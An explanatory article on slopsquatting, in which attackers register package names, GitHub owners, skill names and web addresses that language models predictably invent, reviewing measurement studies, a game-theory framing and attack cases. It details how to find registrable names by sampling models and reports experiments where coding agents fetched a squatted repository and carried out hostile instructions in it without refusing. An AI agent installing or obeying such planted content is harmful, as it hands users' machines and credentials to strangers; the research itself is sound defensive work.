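# Adversaries who reshape the world around a model's predictable outputs

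## How can outsiders exploit a model without touching it?

An outsider can exploit a deployed model without touching it by predicting what it will output and taking control of whatever that output refers to, such as a package, a web address or a page the model will retrieve. The best-documented example is slopsquatting, in which someone registers a software package under a name that AI models invent, so that people who follow a model's advice install that person's code. Computer scientists and economists study the same situation more abstractly, under the names strategic classification and performative prediction, by examining how a decision rule changes the behaviour of the people who face it.

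### One wrong name, step by step

A developer asks a chatbot for a Python script. The large language model (LLM) behind the chatbot writes the script and adds a command to install a package, a bundle of ready-made code that the script depends on. The command fetches the package by name from a registry, a public directory such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. No legitimate project has ever used that name. The model produced it because it resembles the names of real packages. Normally the command would fail with an error message and the developer would lose a minute.

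But some weeks earlier, a stranger had put similar questions to the same model, seen the name in several answers and found it free in the registry. The stranger then uploaded a package with malicious code under that name. So the command works, and the package manager, the program that handles installation, downloads the stranger's files and may run their code on the developer's machine. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) describes this sequence before measuring how often models invent package names.

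Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the company Lasso Security, has already carried out a harmless version of this kind of attack. He ran 2,500 programming questions through several models and noted which nonexistent packages came up repeatedly. One was a wrong name for the command-line tool of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and Willison (2024) reports that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and cautions that the downloads may not have come from generated code. The caution is fair, since a person could easily guess the same wrong name without a model's help. Still, the test shows that a plausible, unclaimed package name can draw thousands of installations once someone registers it.

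This method works with more than packages. The attacker samples the model, looks for a recurring output that refers to something nobody controls yet, takes control of that thing, and waits. In *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), the US non-profit MITRE announced entries for both halves of the method in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The entry for the first half, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Discover LLM Hallucinations*, covers invented commands, organisation names and e-mail addresses as well as packages. The second half, described in MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, is to create the thing that the model made up.

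Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same procedure for web addresses that models invent for well-known brands. It adds that such traps are hard to catch partly because many filters block websites based on their record, and a newly registered address has none.

### How it differs from other attacks on models

A package squatter exploits a model without changing it, unlike an attacker who poisons the training data by planting material for the model to learn from. According to Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the squatter only needs to be able to register packages, and doesn't have to break into the model's provider, retrain the model, or have special access to the victim's computer.

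Other attacks rely on a specially crafted input, such as an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In the package case, the victim writes the input, which is an ordinary question.

In prompt injection, an attacker gets instructions into the text that a model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In the targeted form, the attacker sends a chosen victim an e-mail or calendar invitation containing instructions. In the untargeted form, the attacker publishes the instructions somewhere on the internet and hopes that models will retrieve them. Anyone can put instructions on an obscure page, but few models will ever fetch it. A popular page would reach many models, but the attacker would usually have to break into a secured server first.

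Attackers can exploit the addresses that models invent. If many models, asked for a popular project, give the same wrong address, an attacker can put a page there and receive some of the traffic meant for the project, without breaking into anything. The page may contain malicious code, or it may contain instructions for the model, in which case the squatted address delivers a prompt injection.

These attacks can also overlap with poisoning. Publishers often distribute large training datasets as lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the contents. Some of those addresses expire, and according to the ATLAS text that MISP mirrors, an attacker can acquire an expired one and put altered material there. Like the model's output in slopsquatting, the list is a fixed, public pointer to something a stranger can buy. But this attack changes the model, so it is poisoning in the full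 sense.

### What the stranger relies on

The attack works only if a model's mistakes are predictable, and they may seem unpredictable because language models generate text partly at random. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token; at higher values, it picks other tokens more often.

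A model that samples its answers at random can still repeat the same wrong name if it gives that name a high probability. If the name consists of four tokens and the model gives each a 95% probability after the ones before it, the whole name appears in 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the answers. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. When they excluded unlikely tokens from sampling, the rate of invented names rose slightly, although it should have fallen if those names were unlucky draws. Many of these names seem to be simply the model's most probable answer, and a few repetitions are enough to distinguish them from names that appear only once.

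It is less clear why a model would often produce the same nonexistent name. Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name, or by the name of a module inside it, and models learn these names. Models also apply naming conventions to packages that don't follow them. Since providers train on much the same public text, both causes would lead different models to the same error, and Churilov found 104 names that all five tested models invented.

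The stranger also has to be able to claim the name. PyPI's *Common questions* describes the projects it lists as the work of other members of the Python community. Anyone with an e-mail address can upload a package for free, and according to Churilov neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload. The first user to submit information for a name becomes its owner, according to *The Python Package Index (PyPI)*, an older page of the official Python documentation. PyPI does prohibit some names, and npm lets an organisation own a prefix under which no outsider can publish. Web addresses cost a little money but take only moments to register.

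Outsiders can also exploit the search queries a model writes. When a question calls for current information, a model connected to a search engine writes a query, the engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the surrounding software copies text from some of them into the model's input, next to the user's question. The model then uses all of this to write its answer, an arrangement engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. An outsider who can guess the query, and who knows what sort of page the system tends to select, can write that page in advance. The model may then pass on what the outsider wrote, even if it invents no names and works exactly as its makers intended.

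The last element is an agent, an AI system that carries out actions, such as installing software, rather than only suggesting them. With a plain chatbot, a person has to copy the command and run it, and may notice a problem. An agent that has the name can install the software by itself. Spira and colleagues give the example of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, where a project's address contains both its owner and its title. Users remember the title and ask the agent to fetch the project, so the model has to supply the owner. If it supplies the wrong one, the agent may retrieve a stranger's files, whose text then enters the model's input and can steer what the agent does next.

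People also pass invented names on to agents. In one case, a model made up the name of an npm package, and developers copied it from one skill file (a set of written instructions for agents) to the next. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, claimed the name on 14 January 2026. By then, Eriksen writes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to install the package. The package was empty, but downloads began to arrive.

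### The model as the side that moves first

Game theory has a standard description for a situation in which one side fixes its behaviour and the other sees it and reacts. It is the leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, lays out the version that machine-learning researchers use, with lending and college admissions among the examples:

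1. Chance determines a person's true features x, such as income and number of credit accounts.
2. The leader, say a bank, commits to a decision rule f and announces it, without knowing x.
3. The person sees f and decides which features x̂ to present, perhaps opening another account because the rule rewards it.
4. The bank applies f to x̂.

In the third step the person picks the x̂ with the highest value of

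u(x, x̂; f) = val(x̂; f) − cost(x, x̂),

that is, what the decision is worth minus what the change costs. This choice is the person's *best response*: the action that pays most, given what the other side does.

A deployed language model occupies the leader's place. Its provider commits by releasing it, since the same model then serves everybody until an update. Nobody announces the rule in full, but anyone can sample it. Podimata notes that real followers seldom know the whole rule anyway, and a squatter needs to know only a few of its outputs. The squatter's sum for a name n looks like this:

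gain(n) = N · p(n) · q · v − c.

The squatter's gain from registering a name n is N·p(n)·q·v − c, where N is the number of relevant questions that users put to the model while the trap is in place, p(n) is the share of answers that contain the name, q is the share of those answers that lead to an installation, v is the value of one installation to the squatter, and c is the cost of finding and registering the name. The squatter's best response is to register every name for which this gain is positive. A loan applicant changes their own features to get a better decision from the bank's model, while the squatter leaves the model's output alone and changes what it refers to.

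Moving first is usually an advantage in such games, because the leader can choose a rule with the reply in mind. A provider loses this advantage by training a model as if nobody will reply. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers normally train and test a model on a static world, then release it among people, institutions and other algorithms that observe it and adapt. Their examples are pricing algorithms and job applicants, but the mismatch they describe also fits slopsquatting well. Slopsquatting can't support their much broader conclusions about superintelligence.

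The attack is attractive because N is large. Someone who wants to trick a particular person has to research that person and write a convincing message, then start over for the next victim. A squatter does the work once, and Churilov puts the cost of sampling models on the scale of that study, roughly 200,000 answers, at about $1,160. Suppose, for illustration, that users request ten million pieces of code a day and a name appears in one answer out of 100,000. Models would then recommend that name a hundred times a day with no further work by the attacker, though nobody outside the providers knows the real figures. In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) make a similar calculation for all invented packages and arrive at tens of thousands a day, even with an error rate of a fraction of a percent.

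The attacker also benefits if a few names account for much of the total. In an experiment on the skills that models recommend to users, *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that the 500 most frequent invented names covered 57% of all such recommendations. The share in real use could be quite different because it depends on what people ask.

The squatter cannot choose the victim, so v has to be positive for almost any machine. That suits criminals who collect computers in bulk more than a spy with a single target, and Spira and colleagues have in mind ransomware, cryptocurrency mining and botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines under one operator. The factor q is largely unknown, and low values might be one reason outsiders have so far registered only a small fraction of the names that models invent.

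### Older versions of the same trick

Outsiders were exploiting predictable systems before language models existed. Once search engines ranked pages by their words and the links between them, site owners filled pages with popular search terms and built networks of sites that linked to one another. In game theory terms, the ranking rule was the leader and search spam the best response. Typosquatters register names one or two letters away from those of well-known packages and wait for someone to mistype. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan published a method called dependency confusion. Companies keep internal packages in private registries, and Birsan uploaded packages with the same names to the public ones. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains that the companies' own tools installed the public copies in place of the internal ones because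 the public copies had higher version numbers. The method worked at more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and Willison (2021) put Birsan's rewards for reporting the flaw at over $130,000. Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, points out that finding the internal names was the slow part, because Birsan had to dig them out of leaked files and error messages one company at a time. Now anyone can get candidate names by prompting a language model. The word slopsquatting dates from April 2025, when Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested it in a conversation with Nesbitt about the registries' logs of failed requests. These logs record the missing packages that developers have tried to install, so an attacker who saw them would know exactly which names to register.

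## Which package names do models keep inventing, and does anyone register them?

Researchers outside the registries don't have the registries' logs of failed requests, so they ask a model thousands of programming questions, collect the package names in its answers and look each one up. Months later they can check again whether anyone has registered the names that were missing.

### The first large measurement

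Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of this kind, on models from 2023 and early 2024. Half of their questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other half, a language model turned descriptions of popular PyPI and npm packages into coding tasks. They tested three commercial models from OpenAI and thirteen open models, whose weights anyone can download, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

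A Python import statement names a module, which often has a different name from the package that contains it. Code that uses the image package Pillow, for example, imports a module called PIL. Spracklen and colleagues therefore ignored import statements and collected package names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the outputs. For every sample, they also gave the finished code back to the model and asked which packages it needed, then asked which packages the original question required. They compared all the names with the registries' lists of 10 January 2024.

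The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 different invented names. The OpenAI models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and the open models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. These rates are a lower bound, since a name that a squatter had registered before January 2024 counted as real. They also depend heavily on the method. Lanyado's earlier test found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues found 5.76% and 4.05%.

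A squatter cares less about the overall rate than about whether a particular name comes back. In the rerun test, 58% of the invented names returned more than once in ten tries. But the test repeated the prompts word for word, and a squatter doesn't know how the victim will phrase the question. The experiment did not measure how often a name returns when the prompt is reworded, which would be more useful to know.

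Few of the invented names look like misspellings. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within one or two character changes of a real package, and almost half were six or more changes away. Only 0.17% were packages that had once existed on PyPI and then disappeared, while 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that a model had suggested to someone writing Python. A squatter therefore can't find many of these names by misspelling popular ones, as a typosquatter would, and has to sample the models. Even then, most of the names will apply to a single model, because 81% of them each came from only one of the sixteen models.

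### Five models from 2026

In April 2026, Churilov asked five newer models the same questions, one answer per question, and collected 199,840 answers. The study's fourth version, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in earlier versions, which relied on outdated package lists and counted some correct code as errors.

For the new version, Churilov looked up every name in the live registries using two methods, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart. A name counted as missing only if every lookup failed. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the date of the model's answer, so a name someone registered afterwards still counted as invented. Churilov also removed names that appeared only in import statements and belonged to modules of real packages. Removing these was the largest correction for every model, and all the corrections together lowered the rates by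 about a fifth.

The corrected rates, in percent:

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with at least one invented name | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
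| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented package names per mention and the lowest per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. Churilov had set it to minimal reasoning effort to save money, so its results may not apply to normal use.

All five models fall between the best result of 2024 (3.59%) and that year's commercial average (5.2%), but the rates from the two years are only loosely comparable. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements in the answers, while most of the 2024 names came from asking a model to list packages. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates. It seems safe to conclude that the problem hadn't gone away by April 2026, but it's much less clear whether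 it had become smaller or larger for a typical user.

The best open models now invent package names about as often as commercial ones, at least if DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, is typical. Small open models still invent them more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, several of them small and open, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. One small Qwen model invented 48,330 of 100,896. The 24.7% figure also depends on the counting rules, and would have been 32.3% if modules that come with Python itself had counted as invented packages.

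How often models invent package names also depends on the prompt. The models Churilov tested invented 2.3% to 3.1% of the packages they mentioned when answering Stack Overflow questions, and 4.8% to 5.4% when answering the tasks that a language model had written. Spracklen and colleagues had found more invented names for recent topics than for older ones.

### Names that all five models invent

On average, two of the five models shared only 22% of the names that either one invented. But all five invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Those names are about 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study, yet by Churilov's counts they make up 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or about 42%. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all four providers.

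Not all of the 104 names are available to register. Four of the npm names begin with a prefix reserved for the makers of Ember, a JavaScript framework. Socket, a company that scans packages for malware, judged the other twelve available. PyPI's security team told Churilov that outsiders could register 41 of the names on the original, longer list, but did not say which ones, so the number for the corrected list is unknown.

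Churilov attributes the invented names that models share to informal package names in public text and to naming conventions that models apply too broadly. In either case, a fix by one provider would not change the names that other providers' models invent.

Models can invent package names by applying a naming convention too broadly. Many npm packages have names made of an owner's prefix, a slash and a title. Ember's `@ember/service` module looks like one of these packages, but Ember ships it inside its main package, so there is nothing to install under that name. A model that has learned the naming pattern treats the module as a separate package.

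Churilov tested neither explanation, and the evidence on overlap is mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have only 17.6% of their invented names in common, close to the lowest for any pair, though two models from the same company should invent largely the same names if shared training text caused most of them. Spracklen and colleagues also found that models from one family, presumably trained on much the same data, mostly produced different names.

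Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found something closer to the opposite when they took 85 prompts on which a small Llama model kept giving suspect names and tried them on a larger Llama model. The larger model failed on 71 of them, often with the same names. Many of these prompts were written to tempt a model into inventing something, so the agreement may partly reflect the prompts. Shared text and conventions probably explain the 104 common names well, but they explain much less of the long list of names that only one model invents.

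### Six months of registrations

On 29 April 2026 Churilov sent the shared names to PyPI's security team and to Socket, and the next day accidentally uploaded the list to a public repository, where it stayed public until 7 November. The other invented names had never been public, so Churilov could test whether people act on such a list. If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered more of the published names than of the unpublished ones.

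Churilov wrote down the analysis method before looking at any registrations. In about six months, people had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or roughly 1% of each group. The main test, which was narrower, compared published names with names that exactly four of the five models invent, matched by length and by how often the models produced them. In that test, people had registered 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 comparison names.

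Because the numbers were so small, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the share of registered names from 1% to about 10.5%, by Churilov's calculation. The 95% confidence interval does exclude an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but publication could still have tripled the 1% rate. It's also unclear how many people saw the list. Churilov knows of 20 downloads of an archive that contained it and of one public copy of the repository. The result is weak evidence about what would happen if a list like this circulated among criminals.

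A more basic limitation of the 1% figure is that the study has no comparison group of plausible names that models don't invent. People register new packages all the time, npm holds about 4.2 million names, and some of the 25 registrations would surely have happened without any language model. The timing is consistent with this, because a steady rate of unrelated registrations would give a median delay near the middle of the 191-day period, and the median for the unpublished names was 89 days, counted from 30 April. So the 1% is better read as a rough upper limit on deliberate squatting of these names over those months than as an estimate of it.

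The contents of the packages don't settle the matter either. Churilov did not inspect the files of 22 of the 24 packages with unpublished names. Of the other two, one was empty, and its publisher said it was there to reserve the name. The other had contained malware, and npm had replaced it with a placeholder. The one package with a published name had no code in it. Security researchers also register names to keep attackers out, so even a deliberate registration isn't necessarily hostile.

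Churilov found at least 23 package names, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, that the models suggest and that had hosted malware before the experiment. The registries had since removed the malware, but the models kept recommending the names. This is a hazard wherever someone can register such a name again. On npm, placeholders prevent anyone from registering the 13 names for as long as the placeholders remain.

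We can't tell from the 23 names whether the earlier attackers chose them because models invent them. Spracklen and colleagues cite a count of 245,000 malicious packages that researchers found in open-source registries in 2023, many with names that resemble those of real packages. With so many, some will match names that models produce independently. The models may also have learned a few of the 23 names from text about the malware.

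Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) reports that a malicious npm package still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, after npm had put a security hold on it. Models confuse the package's name with that of a real plugin. Xygeni sells security software, and automated scanners and mirrors also download packages, so it's hard to say how many of those downloads came from developers who had followed a model's advice.

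### When the name already exists

Raj and Sahu wanted to protect people who run small models on their own computers. They wrote 300 Python requests, about a third of them adversarial, and built a tool that checks every package name in the answers. The tool flags a name as invented if PyPI has no package under it. Otherwise, a statistical classifier uses the name and a few facts about the package to determine whether it looks suspicious.

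The tool flagged 179 of 823 package names, of which 89 were missing from PyPI and 90 existed. Raj and Sahu describe the 90 existing packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, and call this their most surprising result. If they are right, strangers have already registered about half of the wrong names that small models produce, compared with 1% in Churilov's study.

The flags can't support that conclusion. The classifier gets 82% of its signal from how many maintainers a package has and whether its page links to GitHub. PyPI's public interface shows maintainers only to administrators, so the recorded count is roughly zero for nearly every project. A small, legitimate package without a GitHub link therefore looks much like a squat. Raj and Sahu acknowledge this and have not checked which flagged packages are legitimate, though one flagged name belongs to a Mozilla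 project.

The list of flagged names points to another problem, the same one that Churilov had to correct. The most frequent name is `pil`, with 36 of the 90 flags, but any program that uses Pillow correctly has to import PIL. The tool reads import statements and translates a module's name into the package's name only if PyPI has nothing under the module's name. Since somebody has registered `pil`, the tool skips the translation and flags the code. The same could have happened with `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are all modules in well-known packages. Together with `pil`, they account for 54 of the 90 flags. Raj and Sahu don't separate install commands from import statements, so some of the 54 may be real mistakes, but many could be correct code.

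These packages can still cause trouble. A developer who runs a correct program, gets an error about a missing module and installs the package with that module's name will end up with a stranger's package. A name that a squatter has already registered will also pass any check that only confirms the name exists. Showing that a package is an attack, though, would require finding malicious code in it and some evidence that its owner was counting on models' mistakes.

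The rates in this study also varied widely with the request. After its one retry, the small Llama model gave a flagged name on none of the everyday data-engineering tasks, but on 73% of the prompts in the most heavily baited group.

### The August 2026 campaign

In August 2026, someone published more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. The packages installed remote-control software on Windows, Mac and Linux machines. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* attributes them in its title to slopsquatting, which would make this the first large-scale use of the method by attackers. In the text, the researchers were less certain and wrote that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". They analyzed the malware in detail but reported no test of whether any model invents those names.

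The Hacker News (2026) still quoted the hedge, but Loupia (2026) left it out of the headline, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* ("Nearly 800 malicious npm packages exploit AI hallucinations").

Other companies that followed the campaign described the names differently. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 789 packages from many disposable accounts. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker seemed to generate names automatically by combining recurring terms, such as "bnpl" ("buy now, pay later"), with other words. It does not mention names that models invent.

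The security company CloudSEK (2026), which eventually counted 993 packages, found that their names copy the internal package names of the Russian bank T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff. The prefixes alone tie 850 of the packages to the bank, and only seven point elsewhere. Some names contain the paths of internal services, which an outsider could hardly guess. OSV's public record of one package, *Malicious code in bigops-tinkoff-telephony-mock (npm)* (2026), has the bank's old name in its title.

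Stronger evidence comes from the malware itself, which looks up the bank's internal software repository before contacting the attacker's servers and continues only if the lookup succeeds. It is therefore meant to run inside the bank's network. OpenSourceMalware had found the same bank addresses in the Mac version and thought they might be connection tests or decoys. But a squatter waiting for developers anywhere to follow a chatbot's advice would have no reason to exclude everyone outside one bank.

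The August campaign used dependency confusion, a method Birsan published in 2021 that had also appeared on npm in the months before. The Hacker News reported a suspected link to a dependency-confusion campaign of more than 250 packages in April, and in May Microsoft (2026) described 33 npm packages that imitated several companies' internal names. The attacker may have used a language model to extend the list of names, but those names would be guesses about one bank's systems. Nothing suggests that models recommend them to ordinary developers, so the campaign shouldn't count as slopsquatting.

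Particle.news' *'PhantomRaven' Campaign Exploits npm With 126 Credential-Stealing Packages* summarizes the company Koi Security's findings about an older campaign with more than 86,000 downloads, and attributes it to slopsquatting. If that is right, it would be a far bigger case than any in Churilov's data. The same check is needed here, which means asking the models that were popular at the time for code and seeing whether they produce the 126 names. Plausible-looking names aren't enough to show that models invented them, as the T-Bank packages showed.

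### A large surface and few known attacks

Churilov argues that slopsquatting remains profitable at invention rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. Even the model with the lowest rate produced 605 different invented names from about 40,000 questions. This fairly describes the opportunity, but none of these studies measured how many people install packages registered under invented names.

The best evidence on installations is still Lanyado's harmless test package. Aikido reports that Alibaba had copied the install command with the invented name into the instructions of one of its public repositories. Anyone who followed those instructions would have installed the package without consulting a model, so a single wrong answer can keep causing installations for a long time.

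Few actual attacks have been documented by comparison. Churilov's six months of data contain only one invented name that someone later registered with malware, and the motive is unknown. Other cases have probably gone unrecognised, because victims see only a malicious package and the registry that removes it usually can't tell why the attacker picked the name. But researchers have been looking for slopsquatting since at least 2024, and they could easily confirm a large campaign by sampling models to see whether they invent the names.

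The number is probably small partly because capable attackers have better options than registering an invented name and waiting for a model to suggest it and someone to install it. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026) describes how one group tricked the maintainers of popular npm packages into giving it access, then published malicious updates. One of those packages, axios, has more than 100 million downloads a week. Malicious versions of two others, debug and chalk, affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

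The package names that models invent are well documented, but there is almost no record of criminals exploiting them. That could change even if models don't invent names more often, if more of their wrong recommendations lead to an installation. AWS calls slopsquatting an emerging technique and cites no case of it, but expects it to matter more as companies let agents install packages with little human review.

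## What changes when an agent fetches the thing it has named?

When an agent is allowed to install packages without asking, nobody checks the name first. *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas's overview for Aikido, describes this as the situation that slopsquatting relies on. But the human check was probably never strong. The program npx, which downloads and runs an npm package in one step, asks permission before installing anything new, and Eriksen expects most people to press "y" just as agents do.

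Agents also increase what a squatter can gain. An agent often has access to its user's files, passwords and command line, and the text of a fetched file alone can steer it. In the squatter's sum from earlier, q rises because more wrong names lead to an installation, and v rises because each installation is worth more.

### Why models misname the newest projects

A squatter wants a name that many people ask for and that models often get wrong. Established software rarely meets both conditions, because it appears so often in models' training data. A project that has just become popular meets both, because many people ask agents to fetch it, but the model finished training before the project existed and has to guess the owner. Squatters can find these projects on GitHub's public lists of trending projects.

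Spira and colleagues tested this with ten trending GitHub projects created in 2025 and five famous ones from 2013 to 2018. They gave six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic only a project's title and asked for the command to clone (download) it. They asked each model about each project 100 times, making 9,000 requests in all. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for the new projects and 0.9% for the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a new project, the model never named the right owner.

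Spira and colleagues think the old projects were in the training data and the new ones mostly weren't. That is plausible, but the old projects are also much more popular. Each has more than 180,000 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like, while most of the new ones have fewer than 30,000. An obscure project from 2015 might fare badly too. Newer models will have the projects of 2025 in their training data, but they will have the same trouble with projects that become popular after their training.

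A wrong owner doesn't always give an attacker an opening. Many answers named a placeholder such as "username" or an existing account, which a stranger can't take over. Only 27% of the answers about new projects (1,602 of 6,000) named an owner that nobody had registered, and the share ranged from 2.8% to 58% by project. The 27% figure matters more than the 92% for judging the danger.

To find the best address to register, Spira and colleagues turned the repeated answers into a distribution. For each model m, they calculated p_m(a), the share of answers that contain the address a. They then averaged over the set M of models, so that each model counts equally:

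score(a) = (1/|M|) · Σ p_m(a), summed over all models m in M.

For five of the ten new projects, the highest-scoring address was available to register and scored between 23% and 35%. For the other five, the top address belonged to an existing account, and the best available one ranked between seventh and tenth.

Models from different providers made some of the same errors. Of 1,616 different addresses, only 18 were both unclaimed and given by at least two models, but a few of these came up very often. The models tend to build the owner's name from the project's title in such a simple way that a squatter could often guess it without sampling any model.

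### From a wrong address to running code

These tests measured models on their own. A coding assistant may do better because it can search the web before it fetches anything. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, rarely searched. It produced a usable address in 57% of its runs on the new projects, and 82% of those addresses were wrong. In 26% of all runs, the address was free for an attacker to register. In Cursor CLI, a competing tool, four of the six models usually searched first and were wrong 1.5% to 8% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in the same tool, searched in fewer than a third of its runs and was wrong 71.5% of the time on average.

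The wording of the request also mattered. Spira and colleagues tried nine phrasings of four types, and for each type at least one model was wrong more than half the time. The package studies had left open what happens when a user rewords the question. These results answer that only in part, because they show how often models still name a wrong owner but not how often they name the same wrong owner.

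Spira and colleagues summarise their cloning results as "up to 85%", but it's unclear where this figure comes from. The rate of wrong owners reached 100% for many projects. The closest match is a single project, for which Gemini CLI gave the same free address in 84 of 100 answers.

For a full test of the attack, Spira and colleagues picked another trending project, software for using Apple's earphones with other companies' devices. Four of the six models, when queried directly, gave the same unregistered address for it in 76% to 87% of their answers. The researchers registered that address, then asked six coding assistants (Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot Chat and Cline) to fetch the project by its title. In sets of 20 trials, the assistants fetched the researchers' version 7 to 20 times. In 20% to 65% of the trials, they also carried out the hostile instructions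 in it, either by running a script or by misusing their own tools.

Some assistants read the fetched files immediately, and others read them only after the user's next question. None of the coding assistants refused because of what the files contained.

These success rates come from an unusually good target. The registered address scored 57% across the six models, while no available address among the ten other projects scored above 35%. An attacker working through the list of trending projects would succeed less often with most of them.

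Spira and colleagues used harmless stand-ins, under a protocol that their university's ethics board had approved. They filled the public repository with a copy of the real project, so anyone who arrived there by mistake got the software they wanted. They hid the repository between experiments and deleted it at the end. Their accounts of where they put the hostile files are not quite consistent. In describing the safeguards, they say they added the files only to copies on their own test machine, but in describing the experiment, they say they briefly placed them in the registered repository.

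### Skills with two names

Agents misname other things besides new projects. ClawHub is the marketplace for skills for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers. Each skill has a title for people to read and a separate short name that the software uses to install it. When a user asks for a skill by its title, the agent has to work out the short name.

Spira and colleagues found two ways that models get a skill's short name wrong. Sometimes the model drops a generic word from the title, apparently because ClawHub's own instructions for agents repeat that word so often that it looks like filler. In other cases, the real short name has little in common with the title, and the model makes one up from the title. The researchers requested 14 skills ten times each on OpenClaw, and 127 of the 140 requests led to a name that nobody had registered. For one of the most popular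 skills on ClawHub, with 212,000 installations, four models failed in all 40 trials and gave the same unregistered name in 38 of them.

The 100% that Spira and colleagues report for skills is therefore real but applies only to particular skills. They chose all 14 skills for names that seemed likely to cause one of these two errors, so the overall 91% isn't an estimate for ClawHub as a whole. They again published only copies of the original skills and kept the hostile versions on their own machine. Once a hostile skill was in place, the attacks worked in 40% to 100% of trials on OpenClaw and two related assistants. The 40% came from a GPT-5.4 model that read through the skill's scripts first and sometimes refused to run them.

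*Skills That Don't Exist* used a much broader sample, with 15,000 prompts sent to 12 setups, some of them plain models and some agents. The researchers looked up every recommended skill in the registries and on GitHub. Depending on the setup, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names did not exist. 10,000 of the prompts were based on descriptions of published skills, so they always had a right answer, but nonexistent names still averaged 29.4% on these.

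The skills format dates from December 2025, after most of the tested models had finished training, but its newness only partly explains why models invent skill names. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data extend to January 2026, could have learned about the format, yet it invented 36.7% of the names it recommended without web search. Web search helped less with skills than with GitHub projects, because searching for a name that describes a common task returns many results even if no skill has that name.

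These percentages count each name once, so they don't measure how likely a user is to get an invented name. The coding agent Claude Code recommended nothing for 90.9% of the prompts and produced only 81 different invented names in the whole experiment. But it kept recommending some of those names. The researchers published a harmless skill under one of them, then asked the original question again in an isolated environment. Claude Code recommended the name again and, when told to install it, found the researchers' skill on GitHub and installed it.

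### Web addresses for well-known brands

Agents also fetch web pages, and models invent addresses for them. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026) put 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small commercial models from 2025. Of the 2.1 million different addresses in the answers, about 37% (809,455) did not exist, and threat databases had already flagged 0.6% (13,229) as malicious.

Unit 42 designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses of language models, such as a tendency to accept whatever a question presupposes, and discarded answers that contained no address. So an ordinary user who asks for a company's website will surely get a nonexistent address far less than 37% of the time.

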